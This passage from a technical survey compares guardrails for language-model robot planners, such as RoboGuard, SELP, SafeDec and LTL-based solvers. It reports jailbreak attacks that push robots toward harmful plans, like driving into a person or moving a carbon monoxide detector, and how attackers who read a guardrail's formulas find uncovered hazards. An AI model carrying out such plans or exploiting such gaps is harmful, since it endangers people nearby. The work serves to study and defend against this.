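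Under the main attack, the planner without a guardrail produced a harmful plan in 92.3% of runs. With RoboGuard, harmful plans got through in 2.3% of runs, or about five. The researchers then let the attacker target the guarded robot directly. Harmful plans got through in 2.5% of runs when the attacker saw only the guardrail's inputs and outputs, and in 5.2% when it could also see the guardrail's internal state and the map. These are large reductions, but seven behaviours are a narrow sample of the harm a robot could do, and ten wordings of one behaviour probably tend to succeed or fail together.

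The team also tested the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with 35 harmful prompts, five for each behaviour. Under attack, the unguarded robot complied with all 35, and RoboGuard stopped all 35. The researchers attribute the better result to having been able to make the simulated scenes harder. Chance could also explain it, because with a true failure rate of 2.3%, the probability of no failures in 35 independent attempts is about 44%.

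One of the physical trials shows why the rules have to change with the robot's surroundings. The attacker wanted the robot to find a person and drive into them, but the map contained no people at first. The planner began by exploring, which RoboGuard allowed because it was harmless. Once the robot's sensors had added a person to the map, the rule writer produced a formula that forbade driving to them, and the robot did not continue. No one could have written that formula in advance because the person's location was unknown.

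The evidence that RoboGuard leaves useful behaviour alone is much weaker. The planner completed all ten safe tasks with and without the guardrail, both in simulation and on the robot. But if ten independent tasks all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The choice of tasks matters even more than their number. The robot had to find objects and inspect harmless areas, which seldom brings it close to anything the rules forbid. If the guardrail blocks too much, that would show up on requests such as taking a parcel to a person or looking at a barrier from a safe distance.

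### Why harmful plans still get through

A plan reaches the robot only if it satisfies every formula. If a harmful plan passes even though the map and the translation of the plan are correct, the rule writer either overlooked the hazard or wrote a formula that doesn't express the intended rule. RoboGuard's guarantee therefore holds only if the formulas match the designer's idea of safety.

An experiment by Ravichandran and colleagues supports this. When the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning about the rules, harmful plans got through in 12.8% of runs on the office-building maps, compared with 4.3% when it reasoned first. The percentages match 9 and 3 of 70 prompts, so the difference is six prompts and might be partly due to chance. A further test in the first version, which made the model's output more random, is more convincing. The rate stayed at 4.3% with reasoning but rose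 to 25.7%, or 18 prompts, without it. The automaton test was the same in every condition, so the extra failures came from the formulas.

The paper's example output contains mistakes of this sort. One formula refers to "construction_1", but the map's label is "construction_area_1". A prohibition with the wrong label can never fail, because no command in the plan will contain that label. Another formula expresses "leave immediately" with F, so the robot could delay leaving until the last step, as with the hospital's cabinet rule. An expert reviewer might have caught both mistakes.

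This also explains why the guardrail failed more often when attackers could see inside it. An attacker who can read the formulas can look for a hazard they don't cover, without having to persuade the rule writer of anything.

### Tests by other researchers

Newer planners still need guardrails. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a set of risky robot tasks and recorded harm rates between 9% and 77%. Two other groups tested RoboGuard in October 2026, and both found it weaker than the original experiments suggested.

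Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, repeated the test with the 70 harmful behaviours. Four harmful plans passed with GPT-4o in every role, and seven passed when Gemini-3.1-flash-lite replaced it. Seven also passed with GPT-4o when the attacker could see the formulas and verdicts. Flash-lite is a small, cheap model, so its result doesn't show how well the best models of 2026 would write rules.

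They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which combined ordinary errands with one harmful step. The robot should do the errands and skip the harmful step. RoboGuard let the harmful step through in 9 cases and handled only 16 correctly. In most of the others, it refused the entire instruction or ended up with a plan that was harmless but wrong or incomplete. One would expect this from an algorithm that accepts or rejects a plan as a whole.

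Every harmful plan that passed could be traced to an incorrect formula. In one scene, leaving the oven on with its door open was a fire hazard, but the rule writer produced G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off. The plan left the oven on and so satisfied the formula. In another scene, the harmful step was removing a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet. The rules forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and they required it to end up on the closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it. This requirement is unexpected because the rule writer is not supposed to have information about anyone's goals. The model may have picked the shelf from the map by coincidence, or the rerun may not have isolated it as strictly as the original did.

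Taheri and colleagues were promoting a rival system, which let no harmful plans through and handled 81 of the 97 mixed instructions correctly. A simpler method they tested raises more doubt about RoboGuard. In it, a language model read each plan and judged it directly, without formulas or an automaton. On the 70 harmful behaviours, this judge let through three plans with GPT-4o and two with Gemini, against RoboGuard's four and seven. On the mixed instructions it did worse than RoboGuard, letting through 14 harmful plans against 9. An automaton never misapplies a formula, but this helps little if the model that writes the formula makes about as many mistakes as a model that judges the plan directly.

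In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard and five other guardrails, none of them their own, in a simulated home with 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks. They counted a failure only when the harm occurred in the simulator. RoboGuard roughly halved the rate of harm, to about 24%, with each of two planners.

| Test | Harmful outcomes without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
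|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulated maps | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same, attacker sees the guardrail's state | not applicable | 5.2% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, physical robot | 100% | 0% |
| Taheri and colleagues, same behaviours, GPT-4o | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| Taheri and colleagues, mixed instructions, GPT-4o | 100% | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks, GPT-4o planner | 47.7% | 23.9% |
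| Wang and colleagues, household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 planner | 41.9% | 23.7% |

Wang and colleagues' household figures appear inconsistent. They report that RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the unsafe episodes with the GPT-4o planner and 93% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but intervening in only 7% of episodes shouldn't be enough to reduce harm by 18 percentage points. They attribute the reduction to RoboGuard's ability to send a rejected plan back for revision. Presumably the benchmark counts an episode as having no intervention when RoboGuard rejects the first plan and accepts a later one. If so, the harm rates measure the guardrail's effect better than the intervention rates do.

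The household setting is probably harder for RoboGuard than the original one. The robot in the original tests mostly drove around and looked at things, so a formula that forbids driving to a region prevents much of the danger. The household robot has 17 skills, and the hazards include fires, electric shocks and poisoning. These often depend on which objects the robot brings together or what it leaves switched on, so the rule writer must consider many more combinations.

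RoboGuard does better on usefulness in the benchmark, which provides much better evidence than ten tasks did. With the DeepSeek-V3.2 planner, RoboGuard wrongly blocked 3.3% of the safe tasks, or about 10 of 300. But with the GPT-4o planner, writing the formulas took 7.6 seconds per safe task on average, and the tasks took 2.8 times as long as they did without a guardrail.

### Other ways to fit rules to a scene

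*RoboSafe*, another system in the same benchmark, generates its rules more often. According to *RoboSafe* (2025), the system uses a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to reason before every action. The model checks recent steps for violations of temporal rules and predicts hazards from the current camera image and stored safety experiences. It writes both checks as logic that a Python interpreter can execute. In the tests by Wang and colleagues with the GPT-4o planner, harm fell to 5.8%, far below RoboGuard's rate, but *RoboSafe* also blocked 91% of the safe tasks. Generated rules can evidently be too strict as well as too lax, and a test with only harmful prompts would have made *RoboSafe* look clearly better than the other systems.

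CORE, developed by Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, needs no map. A vision-language model uses the camera image to list safe and unsafe areas with a few spatial terms. On seeing a wet-floor sign in an office, for example, it might mark ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe. Image-recognition software finds the matching pixels, and depth measurements place them on a grid of the robot's surroundings. A filter then changes the robot's motion commands by the smallest amount that keeps it in the safe area. RoboGuard is claimed to make similarly minimal changes to plans. In the experiments, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason about context. But its rules cover only where the robot may be, so they cannot express an order of events such as the hospital's sign-in rule.

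When rules are written afresh for each scene, a good rule from one day may also be missing the next. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) proposes a store of reusable constraints, from which a small model selects those that apply to the current task and scene. Selecting constraints by similar wording works poorly, because a constraint can mention the right objects and still be irrelevant to what is happening. A second model checks the finished plan, suggests corrections and identifies which constraints should have applied. Any new ones go into the store. People could read and correct the store between missions, which would bring back some of the human review that RoboGuard removed.

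## Blocking forbidden steps while the plan is written

The Safety Chip and RoboGuard accept or reject what the planner has already proposed. After a rejection, the planner may propose another forbidden step, and each attempt takes time. Wu and colleagues designed SELP to apply the rules while the model generates the plan. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation before it writes one, so a program can remove the forbidden continuations and let the model choose among the rest. Programmers already used this technique, called constrained decoding, to make language models write well-formed code and data.

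### How SELP masks an action

SELP starts from an English command that contains both the task and the rules. A fine-tuned model translates the command into LTL many times, and the program keeps the most common meaning and converts the resulting formula into an automaton. The planner then writes the plan one action at a time. After each action, the program checks, as the Safety Chip does, whether the automaton can still reach an accepting state. If it can't, SELP sets that action's probability to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and samples again, without sending the planner a message.

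In the published example, a drone must not visit landmark A before landmark B. The planner has written "Goto" and gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04, which leaves 0.02 for everything else. It picks A, but this would put the automaton in a state with no path to acceptance, so the program changes A's probability to 0. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.25. Dividing by this total gives 0.19 / 0.25 = 0.76 for B and 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16 for D. The planner then picks B, which passes the check.

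B is still 4.75 times as likely as D, so the mask has kept the relative probabilities of the permitted places. The program doesn't have to test every place in advance. It can remove forbidden actions only as the planner picks them, and each permitted action will have the same chance of being chosen as if it had removed all the forbidden ones at the start.

### Training the planner on fast plans

A plan that satisfies the formula can still be slow. For example, a drone may obey every rule while flying back and forth between the top and bottom floors. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their planner to produce fast plans. For each training task, they searched the automaton for plans that satisfied the formula, ran these in a simulator and kept the one that finished soonest. They then fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a small open-weight model from 2023, on about 37,000 examples for a drone and 29,000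 for a robot arm. In the five-rule drone task described earlier, the planner's route took 360 seconds with fine-tuning and 552 seconds without it.

### Tests with a drone and a robot arm

The simulated drone had to visit rooms in a building with twelve rooms on three or four floors. The arm had to move coloured blocks from racks into boxes. Wu and colleagues tested each robot on 500 tasks, spread over 100 layouts not used to train the planner, with one to five rules per task. A plan counted as safe only if it satisfied the whole specification, including the task itself, so this "safety rate" is stricter than the one in the Safety Chip experiments.

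| System | Language model that plans | Drone: safe plans | Drone: planning time | Arm: safe plans | Arm: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b alone | Llama2-7b | 5.2% | 1.2 s | 3.0% | 3.3 s |
| GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | GPT-4 | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Brute-force search | none | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP | fine-tuned Llama2-7b | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |
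| SELP without masking | fine-tuned Llama2-7b | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning on plans | Llama2-7b | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |

SELP and the Safety Chip use different models, and only SELP's planner was trained on thousands of similar tasks, so SELP's lead does not show that masking beats re-prompting. Without that training, SELP did worse than the Safety Chip with the drone and better with the arm. This is still an impressive result for masking, since the untrained model produced almost no safe plans without it. The planning times also depend on the models, since a call to GPT-4 is slower than a step of a small local model.

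Comparing SELP with versions that have parts removed gives a cleaner measure of what each part adds. Masking added 14.4 percentage points for the drone and 24.0 for the arm. Fine-tuning added 17.4 and 12.2 points, respectively, and cut the drone's average execution time from 968 to 582 simulation steps. Some of the training carried over from the drone to the arm, where a planner trained only on drone tasks produced safe plans in 87.2% of tasks.

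Any plan that brute-force search finds satisfies the formula, so it failed only when it reached the 300-second limit that Wu and colleagues set. Its score therefore depends on the time limit and the search method, and a better search algorithm might have closed much of the gap.

SELP blocks every step its formula forbids, even when the formula is wrong. It translated commands into formulas correctly in 98.0% of drone tasks and 95.2% of arm tasks, so translation errors probably explain part of why it didn't reach 100%. SELP has no feedback mechanism that could catch such an error later, although Wu and colleagues suggest generating a new plan when the first one doesn't match the command.

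Masking also requires control over the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often restrict. A robot's owner could imitate masking by repeating the same prompt until the model proposes a permitted action. In the example with landmarks A and B, this would take four attempts on average, because permitted actions have a total probability of 0.25. If their total probability were only 0.001, it would take about a thousand.

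### Steps that the automaton permits but the robot cannot take

SELP's test checks whether some sequence of propositions leads to acceptance, but not whether the robot can make those propositions true. Suppose the hospital robot goes through a one-way door before it has collected the drug. It has broken no rule, and the automaton still contains a path on which *delivered* becomes true, so the program permits the step. But the robot can't get back to the cabinet. The SELP experiments were unlikely to reveal this weakness, because the drone could apparently fly from any room to any other.

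The remedy is to track the state of the world as well as the rules, as the synthesis method described earlier does. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this during decoding. Its automaton records, for example, whether the robot is holding a plate and whether the dishwasher is open, and permits "put the plate in the dishwasher" only when both are true. The automaton also includes the goal, so the planner can't stop before reaching it.

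Such an automaton is large, and a language model writes each action as several pieces of text, which multiplies the size. For a typical household task, a single automaton for both the text and the world would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues instead use one automaton for the spelling of each action and another for the order of actions, which together have about 57,000 states and need less than two gigabytes.

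On 342 tasks in VirtualHome, the simulated home also used for the Safety Chip, this raised the success rate of Llama 3 8B from 21.3% to 90.4%. On 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, another household benchmark, success rose only from 10% to 34%, although the share of plans that ran to the end rose from 16% to 89%. Success rose less on BEHAVIOR because its prompts supply only 24% of the preconditions that the automaton needs, compared with 82% for VirtualHome. The researchers filled in the missing preconditions with the benchmark's published list of object types and a few general rules, but the resulting constraints were also too strict and rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans.

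The method also worked on a physical robot arm. In 60 trials of three tasks, every plan as written respected the preconditions and reached the goal, compared with 3 of 60 from the same model without constraints. The arm completed 51 of the 60 trials. In the other nine, it misperceived an object or failed to carry out the movement. The automaton starts from the state the robot perceives, so the guarantee covers only the world as the robot's software represents it.

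### How a mask can distort a plan

Even a mask with a perfect world model can push the planner into an odd plan. The ideal method would choose among complete plans that obey the rules, in proportion to the probability the model gives each of them. For a single action a, this means

P(a | the plan obeys the rules) ∝ P(a) × P(the plan obeys the rules | a).

A mask replaces the last factor with 1 if any permitted continuation exists and with 0 if none does. Suppose the planner gives two permitted actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without a mask, it would finish with a rule-abiding plan 1% of the time after the first action and 90% of the time after the second. A mask leaves the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, but the ideal method would choose the first action only 1.6% of the time, since (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.016. A masked planner that takes the first action still produces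 a permitted plan, but only because the mask forces it through steps to which it gives low probability.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured how much this lowers the success rate. With the same automata, plain masking solved 81.7% of the VirtualHome tasks, slightly fewer than a search through the automaton without a language model (83.8%). When they replaced the 0-or-1 factor with a rough estimate that treats all later actions as equally likely, success rose to 90.7%. But when the model had to list intermediate goals instead of actions, masking did about as well as the estimates and far better than the search (88.7% against 72.5%).

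Masks that enforce only the format can hurt performance much more. In the same VirtualHome tasks, a mask that allowed any correctly written action reduced success from 21.3% to 1.4%, even though 97.3% of the plans ran without an error. The model tended towards the shortest well-formed plans, which achieved nothing. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) reports a milder effect in translation from English to temporal logic, where a model was more accurate with the grammar only in its prompt than when the decoder also enforced it.

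In the SELP experiments, masking increased the drone's average execution time from 541 to 582 steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the changed probabilities. But the average covers only safe plans, and masking added safe plans for tasks that the planner would otherwise have failed. Those tasks may have needed longer routes, which would raise the average even if the changed probabilities did not lengthen any plan.

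### Masking movements instead of planned actions

Some newer robots have no written plan to check. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs small movements, such as "forward 20 centimetres" or "turn 30 degrees". These commands contain no information about rooms or hazards, so a program has to predict where each movement would take the robot.

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) does this for three navigation models that choose from a fixed list of movements. The rules are STL formulas about the robot's position. Before the navigation model chooses, a simple motion model predicts the robot's next position for each movement. The hard version gives zero probability to any movement that would break a rule. The soft version raises the probability of movements with higher robustness. It never rules a movement out completely, partly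 because the prediction may be slightly off and a movement that looks unsafe may be safe.

The researchers compared both versions with an outside filter, which let the model choose a step and replaced it with a harmless movement, such as turning on the spot, if it would break a rule. They tested four rules: stay out of certain areas, stay inside permitted areas, stay out of one area until reaching another, and never return to an area after leaving it. The ranges below leave out the rule about permitted areas, which closely resembles the first, and cover the nine combinations of the three models with the other three rules, with 200 simulated runs per combination.

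| Method | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 71–84% | 79–82.5% |
| Outside filter | 100% | 66.5–78.5% |
| SafeDec, hard version | 100% | 69.5–81% |
| SafeDec, soft version | 83–96% | 74–83.5% |

This comparison tests the case for enforcing rules during generation better than the one between SELP and the Safety Chip, because the hard mask and the filter used the same models and rules. The hard mask completed more tasks than the filter in all nine combinations, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The advantage is small, and a filter that substituted the model's second choice instead of a fixed movement might have done as well.

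SafeDec checks only one movement ahead, so it can enforce prohibitions but not obligations. If a robot must reach a charger within 60 steps, no single movement breaks the rule until it is too late. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) adds a backup controller trained only to satisfy the formula. For each possible movement, a program simulates that movement and then runs the backup controller until the deadline. The movement stays available only if the simulated run satisfies the formula. Unlike SELP's test, this test finds a continuation that the robot can physically carry out, at least in the simulation. But it may forbid movements from which a better backup controller could have recovered.

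In one test, the formula required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. None of the three navigation models ever satisfied the formula without the mask, and all of them satisfied it in every run with the mask. The mask reduced how often the models found the laptop, by amounts that varied widely. One model's success rate fell from 100% to 99%, while another's fell from 81.5% to 59% with the more restrictive of two backup controllers. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the formula will hold if the motion model is exact and the backup controller can satisfy the formula from the start. The simulator met both conditions, so the masked models were expected to satisfy the formula in every run.

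A movement can also obey every rule yet leave the model unable to finish its task. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested a soft decoder inspired by SafeDec on tasks that included finding and picking up objects. It reduced the penalty score for safety violations by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Some of the apparent safety came from runs that ended early, which gave the robot fewer chances to hit something. Their own method intervenes only at signs of trouble, such as a repeated failed movement, and then also considers whether each alternative is likely to lead to a safe finish. It kept task success within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's, but it reduced the penalty score by only 2% to 58% and offers no guarantees.

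Masking individual movements also requires a finite list of them, but many vision-language-action models produce continuous motion. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a general vision-language model writes continuous movements as numbers in text, which a decoder can constrain. However, the grammar used there enforces only the format, and requirements such as a valid gripper position have to be stated in the prompt.

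Other researchers give the formula to the model as an input. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the English instruction with temporal logic. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instruction and adds an STL formula, after training the model on runs that satisfy or violate such formulas. In simulated drone flights, this increased the share of runs that satisfied the formula by 25 to 41 percentage points and reduced task success by at most 1.8 points. The model can still choose a forbidden movement, because the formula influences its output but doesn't block any movements.

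## Translating the instruction and letting a solver plan

In SELP and the Safety Chip, a language model chooses the robot's actions, and the system intervenes when a choice breaks a rule. In another approach, the language model only translates the task into a temporal-logic formula, and a search algorithm finds the plan. Roboticists call such a plan correct by construction, because the algorithm returns only plans that satisfy the formula. The algorithm can also find the shortest permitted route.

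Most experiments with this approach date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3, GPT-4 or smaller models. Their measurements of how well language models translate or plan are out of date, but comparisons between methods that used the same model are still informative.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Lang2LTL, which translates an instruction in four steps, much as the Safety Chip translates its rules. Suppose a user tells a drone to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank.

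1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that name places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A program compares the meaning of each phrase with the entries in a database of landmarks and picks the closest ones, *walmart* and *chase*.
3. The program replaces the phrases with letters, and a small fine-tuned language model translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
4. The program puts the names back, which gives F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase).

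The letters make the third step much easier. The translation model needs to learn how English expresses order and avoidance, but not the landmarks of any city, so the system can move to a new city without retraining if somebody supplies that city's database. On 2,100 commands about 21 cities, Lang2LTL produced the right formula 81.8% of the time. Finding the phrases and matching them to landmarks each worked about 98% of the time, so most of the errors must have come from the third step. Accuracy fell when a command needed a type of formula that was missing from the training data.

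Liu and colleagues also tested Lang2LTL on a Spot robot in two indoor spaces. They report that it handled 52 commands correctly, against 23 for the program-writing system Code as Policies. Twelve of the 52 were impossible, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter", and the planner refused all twelve. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the other six commands on the full list of 58. Lang2LTL mistranslated all six, while Code as Policies got two of them right. One of those two was to visit the counter at least six times. Lang2LTL could handle "at least five times" but not six, whereas a program with a loop can handle either about as easily.

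### Searching the map and the automaton together

Once the formula is written, the planner has to find a route that satisfies it. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues, 2025) pairs every position on the robot's map with every state of the formula's automaton and searches the resulting graph. This is the synthesis method described earlier, applied to a map with distances.

For example, a hospital has a pharmacy and a ward with a door between them, and each room also has a door to the hallway, where the robot starts. The ward is 2 metres from the robot, the pharmacy is 7 metres away along the hallway, and the two rooms are 2 metres apart. The instruction is to go to the ward, but only after visiting the pharmacy, which is written F ward ∧ (¬ward U pharmacy). The automaton starts in *waiting*, moves to *ready* when the robot reaches the pharmacy, and then to *done* when the robot reaches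 the ward. If the robot enters the ward before the pharmacy, the automaton moves from *waiting* to *failed*.

Three places and four states make twelve nodes. The planner always continues from the node with the shortest total distance so far.

| From | Move to | New state | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallway, waiting | ward | failed | 2 m (discarded) |
| hallway, waiting | pharmacy | ready | 7 m |
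| pharmacy, ready | ward | done | 9 m |
| pharmacy, ready | hallway | ready | 14 m |

The planner stops searching at 9 metres because *done* is an accepting state and every other open node is farther away. The ward is forbidden in the *waiting* state and required in the *ready* state, so one search determines the order of the visits and the route.

A system that first splits the instruction into "go to the pharmacy" and "go to the ward" can get this wrong. If it gives the first errand to an ordinary navigation program, the program takes the shortest route to the pharmacy, which is 4 metres long and goes through the ward. If the door between the hallway and the pharmacy is locked, the solver's search runs out of nodes without reaching *done*, which shows that the task is infeasible on this map.

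On a real map, the positions are small squares of floor. Rabiei and colleagues search them with A*, a standard algorithm that adds each node's distance from the start to an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate accounts for the visits the automaton still requires. Because the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the search can try promising nodes first and still find the shortest route.

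### Adding deadlines and checking the translation

Lang2LTL cannot express a time limit such as "within two minutes", and it doesn't check whether its formula matches the instruction. *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. A language model translates the instruction into STL, which can express time limits, and an optimisation program then computes a path with a time for each point.

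AutoTAMP has two correction loops. In the first, a simple program checks for malformed formulas and returns the errors to the model, up to five times. The second checks the formula's meaning after the planner has produced a path. The model receives the original instruction, the formula and a list of the rooms the robot would enter and when. It judges whether the path does what the instruction asked and, if not, rewrites the formula, up to three times. The model is judging its own work, but comparing the instruction with a list of rooms and times is easier than comparing it with a formula.

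The tests covered six simulated settings, with 200 or 300 cases each. In the comparison method, the language model wrote a sequence of subtasks, and the same STL planner planned the path for each one. The table shows the results with GPT-4, with the best version of the comparison method for each setting.

| Setting | Model plans the errands | Translation, no corrections | Syntax corrected | Syntax and meaning corrected |
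|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, no strict time limit | 92% | 43.5% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| House, strict time limit | 49% | 42% | 59% | 82% |
| Locked doors and keys | 0% | 42.7% | 70% | 87.7% |
| Several robots gathering ingredients | 17% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Several robots sending observations | 0% | 46% | 67% | 79% |
| Several robots passing a bottleneck | 47% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

In the house without a strict time limit, GPT-4 did better by planning the errands itself than by translating the instruction for a solver. The robot could go directly from any place to any other, so planning was easy and translation only added a chance of error. A strict time limit cut the success rate of GPT-4's own plans almost in half but made no real difference to AutoTAMP. The solver is worth using when the constraints interact, for instance when the order in which a robot collects keys determines which doors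 it can open later.

The semantic check added 5 to 23 percentage points, a large gain for a model reviewing its own work. But the check can only help if the planner finds a path, and each round requires another run of the planner.

### Writing the formula as program code

Malformed formulas caused many of AutoTAMP's failures before correction. Rabiei and colleagues avoid them by having the model write Python, which appears far more often in its training data than temporal logic does. They supply one function for each operator, such as "eventually" and "until". The model explains the instruction in a comment, defines the propositions and combines them with these functions, and running the program prints the formula. Since each function puts its operator and arguments in the right places, any program that runs produces a well-formed formula. If the program has an error, the model receives the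 error message and tries again.

Using LTLCodeGen with GPT-4o, a wheeled robot carried out 42 of 45 instructions of increasing difficulty, compared with 32 when the same model wrote formulas directly with an earlier method, *NL2LTL*. All three failures were among the ten instructions that left the user's request unstated, such as a remark about having no date on Valentine's Day and wanting to watch a romantic comedy.

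With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, LTLCodeGen succeeded on only 20 of the 45. All 45 formulas were well formed, so the other 25 had the wrong meaning. Such errors may be harder to notice than syntax errors, because a malformed formula stops the planner.

Writing a program takes about 7 seconds, compared with 2 for one line of logic. Part of the extra text is a comment explaining the instruction, and without that explanation, GPT-4o's success rate on the 15 instructions with complicated orders of visits dropped from 100% to 60%.

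Rabiei and colleagues also tested their system on 150 game maps, on which a character had to reach a series of goals in order. The system reached the exact goals in 78.9% of tests, compared with 7.8% for GPT-4o when it had to write the path itself. Most of this gap probably reflects how badly GPT-4o traced paths through a grid, which A* does without error. On some maps, the planner found no path because the only way to the first goal crossed a later one. The formula forbade visiting the later goal early, even though doing so would probably have been acceptable to the player.

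### Objects that nobody put on the map

Lang2LTL needs a database of landmarks, and LTLCodeGen needs a map on which software has already labelled the objects by type. Neither could follow an instruction that mentions "the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy" if the toy were missing from its database or map. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), by Quartey, Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris, presents LIMP, a system that looks for the objects after receiving the instruction.

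The robot first travels through the building and stores images along with an unlabeled three-dimensional map. When an instruction arrives, GPT-4 writes an ordinary LTL formula and then rewrites it with three robot skills (going near an object, picking it up and releasing it) and a description of each object. A description can use eight spatial relations, such as "above" and "between", and can nest them, as in a cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove. If the description is of a whiteboard in front of a plush toy, image-recognition models find every whiteboard and plush toy in the stored images. A program then places them on the map, compares their positions and keeps the whiteboards that are in front of a toy. It evaluates "in front of" and "left of" from the map's origin, which may not be where the user is standing.

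For each step of the task, LIMP marks the areas near the relevant objects as goals or as places to avoid, and a path planner treats the latter like walls.

In his thesis, Quartey reports a test of LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. The test compared LIMP with two systems that also used GPT-4 and had access to LIMP's object search and path planner. One was based on SayCan and had the model list the steps, and the other was Code as Policies. A plan counted as a success if it satisfied every constraint in the instruction.

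| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | Model lists steps | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Indirect or conversational wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple "move X to Y" | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complicated order of events | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order of events and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

As in the AutoTAMP experiments, the solver made no difference on easy tasks but roughly doubled the success rate on tasks with constraints on order and avoidance. Since the other systems could use the same path planner, LIMP's advantage came from expressing the constraints in a form the planner could apply along the whole route.

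### What the search costs

A floor of 20 by 30 metres, divided into 10-centimetre squares, has 60,000 positions. Pairing each position with each state of a 354-state automaton, the average size in SELP's drone dataset, gives about 21 million nodes.

Some simple-looking instructions produce large automata. If the robot must visit n places in a fixed order, n + 1 states are enough, because the automaton only has to count the places visited so far. If the robot may visit them in any order, the automaton has to record which ones the robot has visited, which takes 2ⁿ states. That is 32 states for five places and about a million for twenty. A* can often finish after searching a small part of the graph, but it is not guaranteed to.

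Tasks that involve moving objects are harder still, because the planner must track the position of every object as well as the robot's. Ten objects that can each be in one of five places have 5¹⁰ possible arrangements, almost ten million, before multiplying by the number of states in the automaton. This is probably one reason Lang2LTL, AutoTAMP and LTLCodeGen were tested mainly on navigation.

Published running times are incomplete. Chen and colleagues list planning time among AutoTAMP's limitations. Like the brute-force search in SELP's tests, AutoTAMP had a time limit, and cases that took more than 90 minutes counted as failures. The full set of experiments took two weeks on four 16-core processors. LIMP reduces computation by first choosing one sequence of automaton states and then planning the movement for each step, going back if a step is impossible. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot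 Instructions with Foundation Models* describes this method as complete, meaning that it finds a plan if one exists, though the plan may not be the shortest.

### Instructions that do not fit the logic

LIMP compared least well with competing methods on instructions that left something unstated. In one, the user mentions liking fruit and asks the robot to put something suitable on the yellow sofa. The formula must specify an object, but the user hasn't named one. A language model that plans directly can choose a likely fruit. In principle, the translating model could too, but LIMP's examples and prompts encouraged it to use only what the instruction mentioned.

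LIMP's planner can't handle some other instructions that are easy to write in LTL, such as a request to patrol a building forever. It accepts only co-safe formulas, which a finite plan can satisfy.

LTL also has no way to refer to a whole class of objects. "Never touch an orange block" needs a separate proposition for each orange block and for each action that counts as touching. Guo, Kingston and Kavraki (2024) argue in *CaStL* that translation into STL doesn't scale to many objects and actions, and AutoTAMP's vocabulary did have only two actions, entering a room and not entering it. But they didn't test AutoTAMP themselves, so they haven't shown that CaStL scales better.

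CaStL uses PDDL and Python instead of temporal logic. A language model writes the goal in PDDL, a standard language that describes actions by what they require and what they change. It writes the other constraints as a Python script, which passes them to a solver that looks for a sequence of actions meeting all of them. The script can forbid an action for a whole list of objects with one loop. In one example, the script keeps the robot out of the backyard until the robot has visited four other rooms. When Guo and colleagues had the model list each constraint individually instead, it did as well on small problems but much worse when there were many constraints.

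With GPT-4o and 11 trials per setting, CaStL succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials in a house with locked doors and in 45% to 82% when a robot arm had to rearrange blocks. Planning the right actions was not always enough. In the simpler block setting without extra constraints, the sequence of actions was right in all 11 trials, but the system found workable arm movements in only seven.

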